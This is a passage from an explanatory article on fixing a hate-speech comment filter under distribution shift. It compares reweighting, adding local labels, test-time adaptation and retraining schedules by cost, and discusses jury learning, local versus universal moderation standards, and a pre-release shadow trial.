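In the earlier example, a good domain classifier would give a comment with the new slang a 16/17 probability of being new, and therefore a weight of 16. The company then retrains the filter, multiplying each comment's loss by its weight.

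Uneven weights make the data less informative. A standard approximation for the number of equally weighted comments that would be worth as much is

(Σw)² / Σw²

The example has 100 slang comments with a weight of 16, 1,900 comments containing the old insult with a weight of about 0.2, and 8,000 others with a weight of 1. They are worth only about 3,000 equally weighted comments. Capping the weights at 5 raises this to about 7,500, but then the slang has too little influence. Either set of weights may hardly change a large network, because it can fit every training comment almost perfectly, and a loss near zero stays near zero when multiplied by a weight.

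Weighting also adds no information about the slang itself. Labelling another 100 slang comments would double the evidence about it and cost very little.

### What a few local labels buy

Evidence from hate speech detection in new languages suggests that the first few hundred labels help most. In *Data-Efficient Strategies for Expanding Hate Speech Detection into Under-Resourced Languages*, Röttger, Nozza and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned models on 10 to 2,000 labelled posts in Spanish, Portuguese, Hindi, Arabic or Italian. They scored the models by macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives the hateful and acceptable classes equal weight. A model pretrained on Italian scored 0.40 with 20 labels, 0.73 with 200 and 0.79 with 2,000.

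Labels from another language helped when local ones were scarce. A multilingual model first trained on 20,000 English posts scored between 0.63 and 0.66 with 20 Italian labels, depending on the English dataset. With 200 Italian labels, this advantage mostly disappeared. For models first trained on one of the English datasets, each doubling of the local labels added between 0.01 and 0.03 to the score, so going from 500 to 2,000 would add roughly 0.02 to 0.05.

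The test posts came from the same datasets as the local training posts, so some of the gain may come from learning the standards of the annotators who labeled those datasets. The company wants its filter to learn its annotators' standards, provided the company recruits the right annotators.

A good score on such a test can be misleading. Röttger and colleagues also used a separate set of about 3,000 test cases per language, including acceptable sentences that are easy to mistake for hate. On the Arabic cases, one model's score fell from 0.60 with 20 Arabic labels to 0.31 with 2,000, while its score on ordinary Arabic posts rose from 0.52 to 0.70. The model was moving towards labelling everything acceptable. The company should therefore test its filter on deliberately difficult comments as well as typical ones.

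Adding labels from another language or country can also make a model worse. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) found that full training on English data generally made a multilingual model worse at processing hate speech in other languages. Lighter training, on 1,000 examples from each dataset, sometimes helped. A company with filters in several countries can find out which countries' labels are useful elsewhere by training a filter on each country's labels and testing it on all the others. *When Does Hate Transfer?* (2026) uses this design for 14 languages.

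Unlabelled comments can reduce the number of labels developers need. *When few labeled target data suffice* (2025) analyses models that developers first adapt to unlabelled target data and then fine-tune on a small labelled sample. In its simplest example, the shift moves the average of the inputs. The unlabelled data show the direction of the move, so developers need labels only to estimate how far the model should change in that direction. This method wouldn't help with an old insult that people now use in a friendly way.

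### Labels during adaptation

A company can also supply labels while the model adapts. *Active Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) introduced this setting, in which a program selects inputs from the stream for people to label, within a fixed budget. *WISE-ATTA* (Huzaifa, Schönherr and Eisenhofer, 2026) used at most one label per batch of 64 images and none for many batches. Its program requests a label when the share of images on which the model is confident is well above that of recent batches. It picks the image on which the model's prediction differs most from that of a slowly changing copy, a sign that the model is still adjusting to such images.

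On the ImageNet-K dataset, one label for every 320 images cut a vision transformer's error from 66.8% to 59.1%. However, a better label-free method could have done almost as well, since ETA reached 59.4% without any labels in another of the paper's comparisons. In that comparison, the paper's own method reached 57.2% with a label in every batch.

Late labels were much less useful and could be harmful. With labels in half the batches, the transformer's error was 58.0% if they arrived immediately, 67.9% after a delay of 50 batches and 92.2% after 150. A residual network's error rose only from 64.6% to 65.8%. On a site with 10,000 comments an hour, 150 batches would pass in less than an hour, so annotators would have to be constantly on call.

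This way of choosing examples could also miss a change in the labelling rule. The filter's predictions for comments with the old insult may hardly change, so the program would rarely select them. The company should itself add comments with doubtful words. It also needs a separate random sample to measure accuracy, because the selected comments aren't typical.

### Retraining on a schedule or after a trigger

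If the target keeps changing, one round of labels won't be enough. Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, compared policies for when to update a model that predicts which borrowers will default. They used 1.35 million loans issued between 2007 and 2018, trained the first model on loans from before 2010, and tested each policy on loans from 2010 to 2018.

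They assumed that retraining costs five units and *recalibration* one. Recalibration adjusts the predicted probabilities without changing the ranking of borrowers. Their trigger measures how much a year's loans differ from recent ones. It does nothing if the difference is small, recalibrates the model if the difference is moderate and the probabilities have become too inaccurate, and retrains the model if the difference is large.

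In the next table, AUC (in per cent) again measures ranking, here of borrowers who defaulted above those who didn't.

| Policy | Average AUC | Cost over nine years |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 60.8 | 0 |
| Recalibrate every year | 60.8 | 9 |
| Retrain every year on the previous three years | 66.1 | 45 |
| Update after a trigger | 64.1 | 12 |

The triggered policy cost 73% less than yearly retraining, but its AUC was two points lower. It kept only 62% of the 5.3 points that yearly retraining gained over never updating. The exact saving is unclear. Rahman and Tabassum report one retraining and two recalibrations, which would cost 7 units at their prices, so their total of 12 may include the initial training.

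They chose the trigger's thresholds after trying 69 settings on the same nine years, with hindsight a real lender wouldn't have. They also assumed the lender knows all of a year's defaults when it evaluates that year, though many loans take longer to fail. They didn't test retraining every three or four years, so the saving may come from retraining less often rather than from the trigger.

The comment filter would need another trigger. Rahman and Tabassum's trigger does nothing when the inputs have barely changed, even if the model's performance has fallen. People could start using an old insult in a friendly way without setting it off. The company should therefore also retrain when accuracy on its regular labelled sample falls below a chosen level.

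### Comparing the costs

Suppose it costs $1 to have three annotators label a comment, $5,000 to train and test a new version of the filter, and $500 a day to employ an engineer. These prices are invented, like the 12-point loss.

| Remedy | Cost in the first year | Most it could regain |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the class proportions (two days' work) | $1,000 | 2 points |
| Reweight the 2021 comments and retrain | $5,000 | 3 points |
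| Test-time adaptation (20 days' work, then $1,000 a month) | $22,000 | 5 points |
| 2,000 local labels and one retraining | $7,000 | 12 points |
| 2,000 local labels and a retraining every quarter | $28,000 | 12 points, and some later losses |

No remedy is likely to reach its maximum. If adaptation regained 1.6 points, the earlier estimate based on photographs of household objects, it would cost $13,750 per point. If one round of local labels regained six points, it would cost about $1,170 per point. With these figures, adaptation would be cheaper per point only if a label cost more than about $39. A specialist's reading of a medical scan might well cost that much, which helps explain the interest in adaptation in medicine.

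Restricting the filter's use permanently would be expensive. If the site received 1,000 comments a day, 19% of them contained the old insult, and a moderator's decision cost $0.50, checking those 190 comments a day would cost about $34,700 a year. The restriction makes more sense for the few weeks needed to collect labels.

### Modelling annotators separately

People in the second country will also disagree with one another, and training the filter on majority votes would discard that disagreement. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) trained a model to predict how each individual annotator would rate a comment. The user then specifies the makeup of a jury of 12, such as six women and six men. The program draws matching annotators from the dataset, predicts their ratings and averages them. It repeats this 100 times and takes the median of the averages.

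On a toxicity scale from 0 to 4, the predictions for individual annotators were off by 0.61 on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard model that makes one prediction per comment. A version given annotators' groups but not their identities was off by 0.81, so most of the improvement came from learning about individuals. For Black annotators, the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65.

Gordon and colleagues also asked moderators of online communities to design juries. On average, the 16 juries they analysed reversed 13.6% of the standard model's decisions. The comparison didn't include a jury that matched the original annotators, so some of these reversals may come from the new type of model rather than the choice of jurors.

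The choice of jurors can change whether the filter hides a comment. In the earlier example, 70% of group A and 30% of group B would call the comment abusive. With seven jurors from A and five from B, the predicted share who would call it abusive is 53%, and the filter hides it. With six jurors from each group, the share falls to 50%, and the filter lets the comment through.

A jury can include only people who labelled the data. No jury drawn from the 2021 annotators would represent readers in the second country, so the company would still need labels from people there. It would also have to store personal details about the annotators, which Gordon and colleagues warn could leak.

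The model also doesn't determine who should be on the jury. A company could select racist jurors, deliberately or by accident, or blame the jury for an unpopular decision. Gordon and colleagues recommend publishing the jury's composition and insist that the organisation using the classifier remains responsible.

### Local norms or one standard

Munir and colleagues favour local judgement. They object to treating Western norms as universal benchmarks, and they regard disagreement between annotators as evidence of real differences in experience. They cite research in the Global South in which men's perceptions of street safety did not reflect the risks women experienced.

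A common standard can also unintentionally favour some people. Zhang and colleagues found that 21 language models almost always leaned towards secular values and individual freedom when answering everyday prompts in English. Their answers matched only 41% of the preferences of people surveyed in five countries.

Others prefer one standard. In 2018, David Kaye, then the UN special rapporteur on freedom of expression, argued that platforms should base their rules on international human rights law rather than the varying laws of states. Röttger and colleagues applied one definition of hate speech, drawing on American, British and European law, to all their languages, but they used it for research and did not propose it as a rule for platforms.

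A common standard can protect people whom a local majority looks down on. If most people in a country see nothing wrong with a slur against a minority, a filter trained on their votes will let it through. A single published rule is also easier for users to know and for outsiders to check. But if its writers don't know how a word is used elsewhere, they may ban a friendly greeting.

This dispute is partly about what comments mean and partly about what a site should allow. The company could ask annotators separately whether a comment demeans anyone and whether the site should hide it. If local people say the old insult is friendly, a shared rule against demeaning others would also allow it, as long as people who know the local usage apply the rule. If they agree that a slur demeans a minority but would still allow it, more local votes won't settle whether the site should hide it. The company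 then has to decide whether to overrule the majority to protect the minority, and it should state its decision openly.

### A trial before release

Before releasing a repaired filter, the company should compare it with the frozen one for four weeks. Both filters classify the same comments from the second country in the background while moderators decide what to hide. The company chooses the settings, release conditions and stopping rule before the trial starts, and doesn't use any of the trial's labels to train or adjust the new filter.

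Each week, local annotators label 400 random comments without seeing either filter's decision. After four weeks, the company has 1,600 labels, enough to measure each filter's accuracy to within about two percentage points. It reports missed abuse and wrongly hidden comments separately for each region and dialect, and compares the filters against the votes of each relevant group of annotators. Small groups will need extra labels, as in the earlier tests by region.

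Each week, the annotators also label 100 comments on which the two filters disagree. The company stops the trial if the new filter is wrong on 62 or more of them. If both filters were equally good on these comments, this would happen by chance about 1% of the time in any one week, and at most about 4% of the time over the four weeks.

The company releases the new filter only if it's clearly more accurate overall and no group's results are clearly worse. Otherwise, it keeps the frozen filter and restricts its use where that filter does the most harm. If the new filter adapts in use, four weeks may be too short to reveal a collapse, so the company should keep the frozen copy running and continue the weekly checks after release.
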